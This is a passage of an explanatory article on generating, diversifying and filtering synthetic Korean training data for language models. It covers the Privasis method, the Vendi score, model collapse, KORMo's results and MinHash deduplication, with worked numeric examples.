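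Son and colleagues then trained two models on about 50,000 examples from one category at a time. The smaller model, Google's Gemma-3-4B, scored 55.8 in mathematics after training on the translated problems and 38.8 after training on the best native category. On a broad test of Korean exam knowledge, it scored 64.2 after training on native exam questions and 53.0 after training on the translated problems. But the mathematics test is itself a translation, and the native exam questions resemble the Korean exams. Each kind of data did best on the test most like it, so a fair comparison would need native and translated questions on the same subjects.

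Translating the reasoning as well as the questions has been less successful. Cohere and the Korean IT company LG CNS report in *Think in English, Answer in Korean* (2026) that they translated 30% of their English reasoning examples into Korean and had 30 Korean annotators review samples. This produced little improvement, and the developers suspected that translation had made the reasoning less natural. Translation is unlikely to be the whole explanation. When Son and colleagues had Qwen3-32B write its reasoning directly in Korean, the Gemma model trained on it scored 25.6 in mathematics, compared with 48.1 for English reasoning and 55.8 for reasoning that was mostly in English but kept key terms and quotations in Korean. The models had learned to reason largely from English, so switching to Korean lowered their scores even when nothing was translated.

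### Where translation is good enough

Mathematics and code translate best. An equation is the same in both languages, comments don't affect whether a program runs, and neither mathematics nor code depends much on the listener's age. *KORMo* (2025) used two open models to translate reasoning data into about 2.8 billion tokens of Korean. For code, it adopted the terms Korean programmers use with one another, which a dictionary translation would often miss.

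Translation is also improving. When Son and colleagues translated the OpenThought problems with GPT-4o-mini, Qwen2.5-72B and Gemini 2.0 Flash, the results made training unstable. Gemini 2.5 Flash, released months after Gemini 2.0 Flash, gave them usable data. Today's models are newer, so experiments from 2024 with Google Translate and Command R probably overstate the language faults a developer would get now. Better translation is less likely to fix the content faults, because a better translator will render an American tax question more faithfully rather than replace it with a Korean one.

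Native examples also take people a long time to write. Aya was a year-long project with volunteers around the world, and its native Chinese training set had fewer than 4,000 examples. A program can translate a million in far less time. *Wolof-Adapted Industry-Ready Open-Weight Language Models* (2026), which covers a West African language with very little digital text, treats translated instructions as imperfect but usable and mixes them with native material. Korean has far more native text, so developers working in it can be more selective about what they translate.

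They can also translate only the instruction in each example and have a model write a new answer. *Building Instruction-Tuning Datasets from Human-Written Instructions with Open-Weight Large Language Models* (2025) describes a Japanese dataset made this way with open models. This method keeps translationese out of the text that a model trained on the data learns to imitate. However, the answers may have the stiffness that Kim and Lee found in machine-written Korean, and the translated questions can still be about foreign topics such as Thanksgiving.

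## How can a model write realistic documents from a few facts?

Jie reported that the joint lab plans to develop ways of generating realistic documents from limited information, but the lab has published no method. The closest published example is *Privasis*, a set of 1.4 million synthetic records in English that Kim created with colleagues at Nvidia and three American universities. Jie's report does not mention the dataset, so its relevance to the Korean plan is an inference, based on Kim leading both projects and on Jie's description of the lab's technique, which closely fits the earlier work.

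The *Privasis* team wanted data for privacy research. Researchers need documents such as medical notes and bank statements to study whether an AI agent leaks them, but the people who hold real ones generally can't publish them. The team therefore invented both the documents and the people in them, without using any real document as a template. Korean developers have a similar problem with the many letters, forum posts and company papers that nobody may redistribute.

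### Why a million plain requests produce similar documents

The simplest method is to ask a model a million times to write a letter from a clinic, but many of the letters would share the same details, because the request leaves almost everything open and the model tends to fill the gaps with whatever is most probable. Suppose the letter has ten details to fill in, such as the patient's surname and the reason for the visit, and the model picks the most probable option for each 70% of the time. If the choices are independent, about 28,000 of the million letters will have the same ten details (0.7^10 is about 2.8%). A developer can make the choices more random, but the model will then also pick more words that don't fit.

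*Artificial Hivemind* (2025) found that, for open-ended requests in general, a single model repeats itself and different models give similar answers, so switching between models is only a partial remedy. *The Multilingual Artificial Hivemind* (2026) found the same tendency across languages, including Japanese, whose grammar resembles Korean's. The gap in variety between models and people was related far more to how well a model handled a language than to how the language builds its words. Korean grammar is therefore unlikely to make models' answers much more varied.

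Researchers dispute how serious the effect is. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (2026) analyzed 50 answers from each of 15 models on 12 topics, and the answers on every topic formed more than two clusters. The researchers argue that the thresholds in the 2025 work cannot distinguish a real collapse of ideas from the effects of a shared prompt and a shared style. But a shared style is still a fault in a training set, because a model trained on a million letters in one style will learn to write that way. The researchers also point out that changing how a developer uses a model costs much less than retraining it. The *Privasis* method is one such change.

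### From a first name to a first draft

The program behind *Privasis* chooses the details of a record one at a time before a model writes the text. It starts with a first name drawn from a US government list of names on Social Security applications, and adds a random age, income class and blood type. A language model then adds a surname, citizenship, phone number and other details, including a life event that it chooses from a list. One published example is Windsor Mwamba, a man with blood type A+ who was about to attend a family reunion in Nairobi.

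Next, the model lists documents that might contain this person's details, and the program picks one at random. As instructed in the prompt, the list includes both common and unusual documents, each with a named source such as a particular hospital or employer. For Windsor, the program picked an appointment reminder texted by Aga Khan University Hospital. The model then lists five possible situations behind the document, and the program picks one. In the situation picked for Windsor, he wakes early on the day of a check-up, nervous about seeing a cousin again after twelve years.

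The format comes from another list. The model describes ten possible structures and tones, without filling in any names or dates, and the program again chooses one at random. Five situations and ten formats allow 50 combinations for the same person and document. A model that has to name a single document will usually name an obvious one. Filling a list requires it to include less obvious ones, and the random choice makes every item equally likely to be used.

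The model then writes a first draft from the profile, document type, situation and format. The prompt includes instructions to use exact dates, precise locations and specific quantities, but to avoid the 15th of the month and numbers such as 12345, presumably because models overuse them.

### Measuring variety with the Vendi score

First drafts often read as generic, so the program runs up to three rounds of revision. In each round, a judge model compares the revision with the current draft for specificity and realism. When the team relied on this judgement alone, individual records improved but the collection became more uniform, because the revisions converged on the same patterns. The team therefore added the Vendi score, which measures variety.

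Friedman and Dieng (2022), in *The Vendi Score*, adapted the measure from ecology, where researchers express the diversity of a forest as an effective number of species. A forest with ten equally common species has an effective number of ten. If nearly all the trees belong to one species, the number is close to one, even if a few trees of the other nine survive. The Vendi score applies this to any collection of items and takes partial similarity into account. For text records, the calculation has four steps:

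1. An embedding model turns each record into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. A similarity function compares every pair, giving 1 for identical records and 0 for unrelated ones.
2. The program arranges these similarities in a square table with one row and one column for each record, then divides every entry by the number of records, n.
3. It calculates the table's eigenvalues, written λ. There are n of them, and they add up to 1. Each is roughly the share of the collection that lies along one independent direction of meaning. The similarity function must be positive semidefinite, a condition that rules out negative eigenvalues.
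4. It calculates the entropy of the eigenvalues, which is high when the shares are even, and raises e (about 2.718) to that power.

As a formula, with 0 × ln 0 counting as 0:

Vendi score = exp(−Σ λ ln λ)

The score for a collection of n records ranges from 1, when all the records are identical, to n, when no two are related. For two records with similarity s, the eigenvalues are (1 + s)/2 and (1 − s)/2, so the score is easy to calculate by hand.

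| Similarity of the two records | Eigenvalues | Vendi score |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 (identical) | 1 and 0 | 1 |
| 0.9 | 0.95 and 0.05 | 1.22 |
| 0.5 | 0.75 and 0.25 | 1.75 |
| 0 (unrelated) | 0.5 and 0.5 | 2 |

If two records have a similarity of 0.5, the entropy is −(0.75 ln 0.75 + 0.25 ln 0.25), or about 0.562. Raising e to that power gives about 1.75, so the two records are about as diverse as 1.75 unrelated ones.

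A thousand pages of nonsense on different subjects could get a high score, so Friedman and Dieng recommend measuring quality as well. The score can also be slow to calculate. According to *Measuring Data Diversity with Embeddings* (2026), the time required generally grows with the cube of the number of records, so twice as many records take about eight times as long. Faster methods exist for embeddings, but repeating the calculation on a million records for every draft would still be wasteful. *Privasis* therefore compares each draft with a random pool of the records accepted so far.

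### The acceptance rule

The program calculates the pool's Vendi score twice, once with the current draft added and once with the revision added instead. It combines the difference with the judge's preference in a weighted sum:

S = α × (judge's score for the revision) + β × (Vendi score with the revision − Vendi score with the current draft)

The revision replaces the current draft only if S exceeds 0.5. The weights α and β set how much quality and variety count.

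As an invented example, suppose that α is 0.6, β is 1, and the judge gives a revision 1 if it is better and 0 if it is not. A better revision that lowers the Vendi score by 0.05 has an S of 0.55, so the program accepts it. If it lowers the Vendi score by 0.15, S is 0.45 and the program keeps the current draft. The rule can therefore accept a small loss of variety in return for better writing. The project page for *Privasis* describes a stricter rule, in which a revision must improve both quality and variety, but the formula in the paper does not require that.

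The team tested the method by generating 500 records with GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, and then leaving out one part at a time.

| Version of the method | Vendi score for 500 records |
|---|---:|
| Full method | 57.3 |
| No revisions | 53.2 |
| Revisions judged on quality alone | 50.1 |
| No record type or format chosen in advance | 39.4 |

Revising documents for quality alone made them less varied than not revising them at all, but adding the Vendi score to the acceptance rule more than made up the loss. The biggest effect came from a much simpler step, choosing a record type and format in advance. Without it, the Vendi score fell by almost a third, even with the acceptance rule still in use. A lab with limited time would probably gain more from a good list of Korean document types than from refining the rule.

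Of the four versions, the one with no record type or format had the greatest variety of word pairs, but its records were the most alike in meaning. Word variety would therefore have been a misleading measure of how much the records differed.

The random pool has a weakness too, because it can miss near-copies. If the program compares a draft with 1,000 records out of a million, a single near-copy in the collection has only a 0.1% chance of being in the pool, so the collection still needs a separate deduplication step.

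### Annotation and removal of failures

After the last revision, a model labels details in the text that were not in the original profile, such as a pharmacy's name or a room number. It then groups related details under headings such as "location". The average record has 39 labelled details in about six groups.

These labels make the records more useful for post-training. For example, if a label gives the time of an appointment, a program can produce a question about it with a known answer. The team also used the labels to make 100,000 examples of a task in which a model has to remove or blur particular details and leave the rest unchanged.

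Finally, the program discards attempts that ended in an error, about 6% of the total. The team also removed 66,894 records of fewer than 64 words, 1,180 with a profile of someone under 18, and 1,232 degenerate cases. A Korean version would need a lower minimum length. Korean usually takes fewer written words than English to say the same thing, so a 64-word minimum would remove many ordinary letters and messages.

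### The finished dataset

The finished dataset has 1,414,871 records averaging 527 words each, or roughly 750 million words in all. Health and wellness is the largest category at 20.7%, followed by government and civic matters at 13.5% and business and finance at 13.4%.

GPT-OSS-120B generated 67.9% of the records, GPT-4.1-Mini 21.6% and LG's Exaone-3.5-32B 7.2%. Qwen3-80B and Llama-3.3-70B generated 1.1% each, GPT-4.1 0.7%, and other models the rest. LG is a Korean company, but its model wrote its roughly 100,000 records in English. The team chose GPT-OSS-120B as the main model because it did consistently well on the diversity measures, wrote long documents and was cheap to run. GPT-5 wrote even longer records, but they had the lowest Vendi score of the nine models compared, so a more capable model does not necessarily write more varied documents.

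Using several models varies the style but complicates licensing. According to the model card for NVIDIA's *Privasis Cleaner 4B*, a small model trained on part of the data, each subset is subject to both the licence of the model that generated it and the dataset's non-commercial terms. The joint lab could avoid this by choosing fewer models, all with compatible licences.

Cost is unlikely to be an obstacle. The team put the cost of generating 10,000 records with GPT-4.1 at about $900. At that rate, a million records would cost about $90,000, less than 0.2% of the $50 million in computing that Nvidia expects to contribute to the joint lab each year.

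The team compared five categories of its synthetic records with human-written collections from similar fields. Each cell below lists the human-written figure first, then the synthetic one. Higher numbers mean more variety, except for similarity of meaning, where lower numbers do.

| Human-written collection and *Privasis* category | Vocabulary | Word pairs | Evenness of word use | Similarity of meaning |
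|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| MIMIC-III hospital notes; health | 0.757 / 0.815 | 0.900 / 0.872 | 6.396 / 7.402 | 0.654 / 0.321 |
| GovReport government reports; government | 0.781 / 0.815 | 0.813 / 0.865 | 7.071 / 7.411 | 0.354 / 0.347 |
| Enron company emails; media | 0.794 / 0.823 | 0.897 / 0.877 | 5.871 / 7.448 | 0.331 / 0.320 |
| Finance Tasks; business | 0.700 / 0.807 | 0.566 / 0.864 | 5.729 / 7.346 | 0.679 / 0.353 |
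| TAB court cases; legal | 0.741 / 0.817 | 0.747 / 0.863 | 7.065 / 7.488 | 0.670 / 0.352 |

The synthetic records were more varied than the human-written ones in 18 of the 20 comparisons, but some of the human-written collections are narrow. MIMIC-III, for instance, consists of notes from one hospital's intensive-care patients, while the *Privasis* health records include therapy notes, bills and appointment reminders, so their greater variety is unsurprising. The synthetic records are almost equal to the government reports and the Enron emails in how varied their meanings are.

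The team also asked seven people to judge whether records were natural and coherent, without telling them where the records came from. They approved 113 of 128 synthetic records and 111 of 128 human-written ones. These readers clearly did not find the synthetic records much worse, but the difference of two records is not statistically significant, and with samples this small the test could easily have missed a difference of several percentage points in either direction.

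Some evidence suggests that the data are useful for training. After training on about 37,000 of the removal examples, a model with 4 billion parameters handled 72.5% of the standard test records without a mistake, up from 53.7% before training. OpenAI's o3 scored 70.3%. On a harder set, the small model got 12.4% right, slightly behind GPT-5's 13.1%. Both test sets were generated by the same method as the training data, but the small model also did well on an independent collection of texts rewritten by people. It leaked information in 10% of cases, the same rate as a model trained specifically on that collection. These results are for one narrow task in English, and improving a model's Korean in general would be much harder.

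### Natural but wrong

Nobody in the blind test had to check facts, and the published examples contain errors that a reader could easily miss. Windsor's reminder gives his appointment as Thursday, 14 August 2023, but that date was a Monday. It also asks him to bring a blood-type card for the family reunion, which no hospital would normally do. His blood type was one of the random details in his profile, and the model apparently added the request to make use of it. In another example, a Cambodian man corresponds in 2014 about a visa from Australia's Department of Home Affairs, which Australia did not create until 2017.

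The method does little to prevent such errors. The prompt calls for exact details, and the judge favors specific drafts but has no source to check the details against, so a draft with the wrong weekday may beat one with no weekday. Invented names and illnesses do no harm because the people are fictitious, but a model trained on the documents can learn their mistakes about the real calendar, real institutions or real laws. The team warns against using the records for clinical decisions or financial analysis.

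There is little evidence on how well the method works in Korean. In a small trial, the team generated Korean and Chinese records with Exaone 3.5, Qwen3-80B and GPT-4.1. Native speakers who reviewed the records found them coherent, appropriate to their context and diverse. Average similarity was 0.34 in one language and 0.36 in the other, close to the 0.32 for English. The team concluded that the method can be applied directly to models whose main language is not English. But its account does not include the number of records or reviewers, a comparison with documents written by Koreans, or a check of speech levels. The trial shows that the method can produce acceptable Korean, but not how often it does so or whether the content is accurate.

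### A Korean clinic letter

The joint lab would have to make some changes if it used this method. Suppose, for example, that the program has to write a letter from a public health centre.

| Step | Choice for this letter | Korean seed data |
|---|---|---|
| Profile | Park Yeong-suk, a woman of 68 in Jeonju with high blood pressure | Names by sex and year of birth, and population figures by age and region |
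| Record type | A letter about a blood test | A list of the documents that Korean institutions send |
| Background | She missed the test because she was looking after her grandson | Facts about Korean health services and family life |
| Format | A short, formal letter with a date and instructions | Blank templates that show the usual layout and speech level |

The American name list would be useless for Korean documents, and a Korean list alone would not be enough because names also have to fit people's ages. Yeong-suk, for example, was a popular name for girls born in the 1950s but would look odd on a kindergarten form. *Privasis* draws ages at random, separately from names, so the Korean program would have to draw them together. Nvidia's existing Korean personas, invented people whose details follow government statistics, are one possible source of profiles.

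The *Privasis* team avoided all reference documents, but the lab could also use real material that contains no private information, such as a health centre's blank appointment form. A list of document types from Korean institutions would be less likely to include an American insurance form than a list that a model produces from memory.

With these choices made, the first draft and a revision might look like this:

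| Draft | Korean | English |
|---|---|---|
| First | 안녕하십니까. 고객님의 건강을 위해 예약일에 방문하여 주시기 바랍니다. | Hello. For the sake of your health, please visit us on the day of your appointment. |
| Revised | 박영숙 님, 지난주에 못 받으신 혈액 검사를 10월 9일 금요일 오전 9시 30분에 받으실 수 있습니다. 전날 밤 10시부터는 물 외에는 드시지 마시기 바랍니다. | Ms Park Yeong-suk, you can have the blood test you missed last week at 9.30 a.m. on Friday 9 October. Please have nothing but water from 10 p.m. the night before. |

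A judge would almost certainly prefer the revision, which is more specific and uses suitable honorifics. If few letters in the pool were about missed blood tests, the revision would probably also raise the Vendi score, and the program would accept it. The appointment date, Friday 9 October 2026, has the correct weekday but falls on Hangul Day, a public holiday when the health centre would be closed. To catch this error, the lab would need a Korean calendar in its seed data and a program that checks dates against it. If the appointment were on Tuesday 13 October instead, the letter would be fine, and the annotation step could label the date, the time and the instruction not to eat.

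The Vendi score might also overlook the stiffness that Kim and Lee found in machine-written Korean. If the embedding model represents what a letter is about but not its speech level, a million documents whose sentences all end in *-mnida* could still score as varied. Friedman and Dieng let users choose the similarity function and average two together, so the lab might address this by combining one based on meaning with another that compares sentence endings and particles. Two letters on different subjects with identical endings would then count as partly similar.

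Inventing people also takes more care in Korea. The *Privasis* team used GPT-5 with web search to check 1,000 profiles and found no real people among them. But nearly half of Koreans have the surname Kim, Lee or Park, so there may well be a real 68-year-old Park Yeong-suk in Jeonju. This is harmless if only the name and age match, but the lab would have to make sure the invented phone and resident registration numbers do not belong to anyone.

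A million letters and forms like these would give developers much more Korean administrative and personal writing that they can share. The documents would help less with worked reasoning and tool use, where the shortage is worst, unless the lab built tasks around them. For instance, the lab could give a model Yeong-suk's letter and an invented calendar, ask it to find a scheduling conflict and move the appointment, then use the labelled date and time to check the result.

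## Why must generated text be filtered, and how is it done?

Generating a million documents costs little, so most of the joint lab's work will probably come afterwards. Jie quotes Kim as saying, "Generating the data itself isn't the problem." Kim thinks filtering the data for quality and choosing what matters takes much more effort. Jie adds that large amounts of synthetic data could make a model worse without proper filtering.

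Synthetic data can harm a model in two ways. The model may learn false facts or unsuitable wording from individual documents, such as a clinic letter with the wrong weekday. It may also learn too narrow a range of language from a million documents that are individually acceptable but too similar. Researchers have mostly studied this narrowing in an extreme form called model collapse.

### Model collapse

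*AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues, 2024) defines model collapse as a process that affects successive generations of models, each trained on data the previous one produced. Rare material disappears first. Later, the models' output has little variety and bears little resemblance to the original data.

The same thing happens with numbers. Suppose you draw 100 numbers from a normal distribution, the bell-shaped curve that describes, for example, people's heights. You calculate their mean and their variance, which is the average squared distance from the mean. Then you draw 100 new numbers from a normal distribution with that mean and variance, discard the old ones and repeat.

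The variance tends to shrink because the mean of a sample lies closer to the sample's own numbers than the true mean does. For n numbers and a true variance of σ², the sample's variance falls short by σ²/n on average, so the expected variance is σ² × (n − 1)/n after one round and σ² × ((n − 1)/n)^t after t rounds.

| Rounds | Expected variance left, n = 100 | Expected variance left, n = 1,000 |
|---:|---:|---:|
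| 10 | 90% | 99% |
| 50 | 61% | 95% |
| 100 | 37% | 90% |
| 500 | 0.7% | 61% |

Statisticians often correct for the shortfall by dividing by n − 1 instead of n, which keeps the expected variance constant. But *Rate of Model Collapse in Recursive Training* (2024) proves that the variance in any single run still eventually falls to zero. The average over many runs stays constant only because the variance becomes very large in a few of them. For example, if a round is equally likely to multiply the variance by 1.5 or by 0.5, the average factor is 1, but one round of each leaves 75% of the original variance.

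Rare words and situations disappear from generated text. Suppose one letter in 10,000 contains a certain dialect word, and a model that has learned this frequency perfectly writes 10,000 letters. The chance that none of them contain the word is 37% (0.9999^10,000). If none do, a model trained only on those letters can't learn the word.

Shumailov and colleagues tested the effect on OPT-125m, a very small language model from Meta. They fine-tuned it on Wikipedia text, had it write a replacement dataset of the same size, fine-tuned the next model on that, and repeated the process. Later models became worse at predicting real text. By the fifth generation, a prompt about medieval church towers produced a passage about something translated into more than 100 languages. When the researchers kept a random 10% of the original text in every round, performance fell only slightly. They did not filter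 the output, so the experiment shows what happens when developers take no precautions.

### Keeping the original data

Developers rarely throw away their original data. *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024) found that a model's error keeps growing if each generation's synthetic data replaces the previous data, but levels off if developers add the synthetic data to the original data.

Turgeman and Tirer (2026) prove in *Model Collapse Is Avoidable Even as Real Data Vanishes* that if every batch stays in the collection, the expected shortfall in variance never exceeds 2/n of the true value, even if no new real data arrive. In the example with 100 numbers, at least 98% of the variance is therefore expected to remain after any number of rounds, compared with 37% after 100 rounds of replacement.

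The error in the mean also levels off. If all batches are the same size, the kth batch makes up 1/k of the collection when it is added, so it contributes at most 1/k² as much squared error as the first. The sum 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … approaches π²/6, so the total squared error never exceeds about 1.64 times that of the first batch. *Universality of the π²/6 Pathway in Avoiding Model Collapse* (2024) extends the argument to many other statistical models.

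Turgeman and Tirer also studied what happens when each round includes some new real data. Any fixed share of real data, however small, eventually brings the estimates back to the true values, but progress slows once more than half of each new batch is synthetic. It becomes extremely slow as the synthetic share approaches 100%.

Other researchers are more pessimistic. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) warns that even a small proportion of synthetic data can cause collapse, and *Preventing Model Collapse* (2026) cites evidence that adding a small fixed share of real data is not enough to prevent it. *Context Collapse* (2026) cites a theoretical result that as little as 0.1% synthetic data can be dangerous. *Position* (2025) objects that some readers have misunderstood an early stability result. That result shows that enough real data prevents collapse, but it does not show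 that collapse is inevitable without enough real data.

Part of the disagreement is about the meaning of "collapse". In the 0.1% result, it means that models stop improving as their data grow, whereas Shumailov and colleagues used it for models that get steadily worse. A developer would want to avoid both, but only the second would ruin a working model.

Experiments on a single round of training are more relevant to the joint lab, because developers would add its samples to Korean text they already have. In the largest of these, *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* (2025), Kang, Ardalani and colleagues trained more than 1,000 English models with up to 3 billion parameters. They compared ordinary web pages with two kinds of synthetic text: web pages that a model had rephrased and "textbooks" that a model had written from scratch.

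The most successful mixtures were one-third rephrased text. With larger amounts of data, they reached the same prediction error 5 to 10 times faster than web text alone. Rephrased text alone was no faster than web text. Textbooks alone were clearly worse than web text, as was a mixture of two-thirds textbooks. A mixture of one-third textbooks overtook web text after about 20 billion tokens.

The joint lab plans to write documents from limited information, which is closer to how Kang and colleagues made their textbooks than to how they made their rephrased pages. That is a reason for caution, but they generated the textbooks with a weak 7-billion-parameter model and filtered them only lightly. The lab could use a much stronger model and filter much more thoroughly.

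### A Korean model trained largely on synthetic text

*KORMo*, the open Korean-English model that KAIST researchers and colleagues released in 2025, is the closest Korean test of training on synthetic text. The team trained the 10.8-billion-parameter model from scratch, and 68.74% of its Korean pretraining text was synthetic. Korean made up only about 5% of the roughly 2.9 trillion tokens, so most of the text was English.

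The team first trained two small English models on 60 billion tokens each, one on filtered web pages and the other on synthetic text. The model trained on synthetic text scored slightly higher on average (45.7 against 44.5) and trained just as smoothly. The team then generated five Korean datasets from English source material, using different prompts and three open models from the Qwen3 and GPT-OSS families. In some prompts, the team asked for Korean settings and uses to limit the American content.

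The first stage of pretraining used about a trillion tokens of mostly ordinary web text, and the second added the synthetic data to better web text. The finished base model did respectably on Korean tests, as these published scores show.

| Test | KORMo 10B | Kanana 1.5 8B | Qwen3 8B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Average of nine Korean tests | 58.2 | 60.9 | 63.4 | 49.6 |
| Medicine (KR-Clinical-QA) | 77.3 | 65.8 | 80.0 | 63.5 |
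| Korean culture and general knowledge (HAE-RAE) | 68.3 | 80.8 | 67.2 | 53.3 |
| Korean culture and language (CLIcK) | 55.3 | 62.8 | 60.7 | 49.2 |
| Korean linguistics (KoBALT) | 22.9 | 26.3 | 26.6 | 17.4 |

Kanana, from the Korean company Kakao, is the most useful comparison because its developers used a similar amount of pretraining data, 3.2 trillion tokens. KORMo did much better than Kanana in medicine but much worse on Korean culture. Synthetic text from English sources may carry over general knowledge better than local knowledge, which would explain this result. But Korean reportedly made up about 10% of Kanana's data, twice KORMo's share, which could also explain the difference. KORMo's developers did not train a second 10.8-billion-parameter model on natural Korean alone, so the effect of the synthetic text is unknown.

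After instruction training, KORMo scored 8.54 out of 10 on a Korean conversation test graded by GPT-4o, slightly above Qwen3's 8.16. KORMo was weak on long Korean documents. When the team hid a piece of information in a long text, it found the information 99% of the time in English and 69% in Korean.

In one failed run that is especially relevant to the joint lab, the team repeated the second stage with Korean synthetic text from a single dataset, written by one Qwen3 model. Korean scores fell to about where they had been early in the first stage, and English scores dropped and fluctuated. The team interprets this as model collapse and attributes it to relying on one generating model and one type of source text and prompt.

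That is plausible but uncertain, because the team changed the model, the source text and the prompts together in one run and so could not separate their effects. Changing about a twentieth of the data also damaged English surprisingly badly, which suggests that something else may have gone wrong in training. Still, using several generators and several kinds of source material is a low-effort precaution for the lab.

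### Accuracy

A program is the best way to check accuracy when a rule can determine the answer. It can check a date against a calendar, run code or recalculate a sum. If the lab writes a document from a list of facts, a program can extract the names, dates and amounts from the text and reject the document if any differ from the list. Details that the generating model added have to be checked against another source, such as a public register or the text of a law.

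*NeMo Data Designer* (Greco, Mulepati and colleagues, 2026) describes Nvidia's open-source software, which filters generated text using programmed checks, comparisons with source documents, and language models that act as judges. The joint lab has not said whether it will use the software, but the published results show how much such filters can remove.

- For database queries, Nvidia generated 300,000 examples and kept 96,500, or 32%.
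- For web research, it started with 50,000 chains of linked facts and ended with about 7,000 usable records of an agent searching for an answer, or 14%.

At those rates, the lab would need about 3.1 million attempts to get a million database examples and 7.1 million to get a million search records. Simple letters would probably pass more often. The low pass rate for search records helps explain why public tool-use data are scarce.

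Many qualities of a text can't be checked by a rule, such as whether a letter of condolence sounds sincere. Developers usually have a judge model score these, using instructions and a scale. Judge models have well-known biases toward longer answers, the first of two answers, and text that resembles their own. They also handle Korean speech levels poorly, as the *LoCar* tests showed. A lab can reduce these problems by swapping the order of the answers, using a judge from a different family than the generating model, and checking sentence endings with a program.

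Even a fairly good judge lets many errors through. For example, suppose that 10% of the generated documents contain a serious error, and that the judge rejects 80% of these and 10% of the good ones. Of every 1,000 documents, 20 faulty ones and 810 good ones remain. The error rate falls from 10% to 2.4%, but a million accepted documents would still contain about 24,000 faulty ones. A second judge would help greatly, but only if it tended to catch the errors the first one missed. Korean readers would still have to check a random sample to find out how many errors remain.

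### Diversity

The lab can plan for variety before it generates anything, as the *Privasis* team did with document types and formats. Greco and colleagues recommend doing the same for topics, difficulty and personas.

Filtering can undo this balance. Suppose the lab generates equal numbers of official notices and casual messages, and a judge that scores formal prose higher accepts 80% of the notices and 40% of the messages. Two-thirds of the accepted documents will then be notices. The lab could correct this by generating twice as many messages as notices, or by judging each type against its own standard. The second approach is better if the judge is rejecting good messages for being informal, because the first would still keep only the most formal messages.

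Curation also involves choosing samples that a model can learn from. The KORMo team wanted difficult reasoning problems to translate into Korean, so for mathematics and science it kept only problems that two Qwen models had both answered incorrectly and rated as hard. That left 217,000 of 2.04 million mathematics problems and 196,000 of 20.66 million in science and related subjects. This method can also keep problems with wrong answer keys, because correct answers to them are marked as incorrect. If 1% of the answer keys are wrong and the filter keeps 1% of the problems, the errors could make up a large part of what remains. The lab would need to check the answers again after choosing the problems.

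### Duplication

Copies waste training time and give some content more weight than the developers intended. A program can find exact copies easily, but near-copies are harder to find because there are so many pairs to compare. Leskovec (2025) calculates in *CS246*, a Stanford course on large datasets, that a million documents make about 500 billion pairs. At a million comparisons a second, checking them all would take more than five days.

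MinHash is a standard shortcut. It works in five steps:

1. A program splits each document into shingles, which are overlapping strings of, say, eight to ten characters.
2. The similarity of two documents, s, is the number of different shingles they share divided by the number that occur in either.
3. A hash function gives every shingle an effectively random number, and the program keeps only the smallest number for each document. Two documents have the same smallest number with probability s, because each shingle in the pair is equally likely to get it and the documents match only if both contain that shingle.
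4. The program repeats this with 100 hash functions, so each document has a signature of 100 numbers.
5. It divides the signature into b bands of r numbers each. It compares two documents in full only if all the numbers match in at least one band.

The chance that one band matches is s^r, and the chance that none of the b bands match is (1 − s^r)^b. The program therefore picks out a pair for comparison with this probability:

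1 − (1 − s^r)^b

| Similarity, s | 20 bands of 5 | 10 bands of 10 |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 0.3 | 4.7% | less than 0.01% |
| 0.5 | 47.0% | 1.0% |
| 0.6 | 80.2% | 5.9% |
| 0.7 | 97.5% | 24.9% |
| 0.8 | 99.96% | 67.9% |

With 20 bands of five, the program almost always catches a pair with a similarity of 0.8 and catches one with a similarity of 0.5 about 47% of the time. Longer bands mean fewer unnecessary comparisons but more missed copies.

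MinHash compares only wording, so it would miss two letters that say the same thing in different words, which a language model can easily produce. Developers can catch these by comparing embeddings, as the Vendi score does. MinHash can also flag documents that should be kept. Two tax notices might share 80% of their text because the law prescribes it, but contain entirely different facts. The lab could avoid this by removing the standard wording before comparing them.

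Duplication is a serious problem in existing Korean data. The KORMo team combined three open collections with its own web crawl and removed repeated text with a Bloom filter, a compact record of which strings a program has already seen. In the stricter of two settings, the filter discarded about 70% of the Korean text. The open collections overlap heavily, so adding up their sizes overstates how much distinct Korean text there is.

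### What is harder in Korean

A minimum word count that suits English, like the 64-word minimum in *Privasis*, can remove too much Korean text. "I will go to the hospital tomorrow morning with my mother" has 11 words, but the Korean version, *naeil achime eomeoniwa byeongwone gal geoyeyo* (내일 아침에 어머니와 병원에 갈 거예요), has only six. The KORMo team discarded documents with fewer than ten words, a rule that would keep the English message and remove the Korean one. A minimum character count set for Korean would be safer.

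Koreans also vary in where they put spaces. "Can do" is *hal su isseumnida* (할 수 있습니다) in standard spelling, but many people write *halsu isseumnida* (할수 있습니다). A program that compares whole words finds that the two versions share one of four distinct words, a similarity of 0.25. If it removes the spaces and compares characters, the two are identical. MinHash for Korean should therefore compare characters, at least as an extra check.

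Particles and verb endings also make Korean text harder to filter. "Hospital" can appear as *byeongwone* (병원에), *byeongwoneun* (병원은) or *byeongwoneul* (병원을), among others, and a simple word-based filter treats these forms as unrelated words. Splitting the text into tokens helps only if the tokenizer suits Korean. According to the KORMo team, Korean tokens make up 1.8% of the Llama tokenizer's vocabulary and 0.3% of GPT's, so these tokenizers tend to break Korean words into small pieces. A filter that counts repeated sequences of tokens would therefore need different limits for Korean and English.

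A tokenizer can also reveal spam in the text it was built from, because only frequent strings become single tokens. When the KORMo team built one partly from crawled web pages, dozens of phrases from casino and escort-service advertisements became single tokens. Tokenizers built without the crawled pages contained just four offensive or gambling-related terms.

The biggest gap was in quality classifiers, small programs that learn from examples of good and bad text and can then score millions of pages quickly. English had several, but the KORMo team found none for Korean. An English classifier relies largely on English words, so it can't be reused as is. The team had Qwen3-32B score about 400,000 Korean web pages from 0 to 5 for educational value, using instructions translated from an English project, and most pages scored 0.

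The team then trained Korean classifiers with fastText, a fast and simple method, on 300,000 good examples and 300,000 bad ones. The good examples included official Korean corpora, synthetic text and the web pages that Qwen had scored 3 or higher. This was a practical solution, but educational value is a poor standard for some of the text Korea lacks, such as text messages to a grandmother, which can be good without teaching any science.

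### What filtering gains at the same training cost

A fair test of a filter requires training identical models on the same number of tokens and changing only how developers choose those tokens. The KORMo team did this with eight models of about a billion parameters, each trained on 40 billion Korean tokens. The team compared two levels of deduplication and four versions of its quality classifier.

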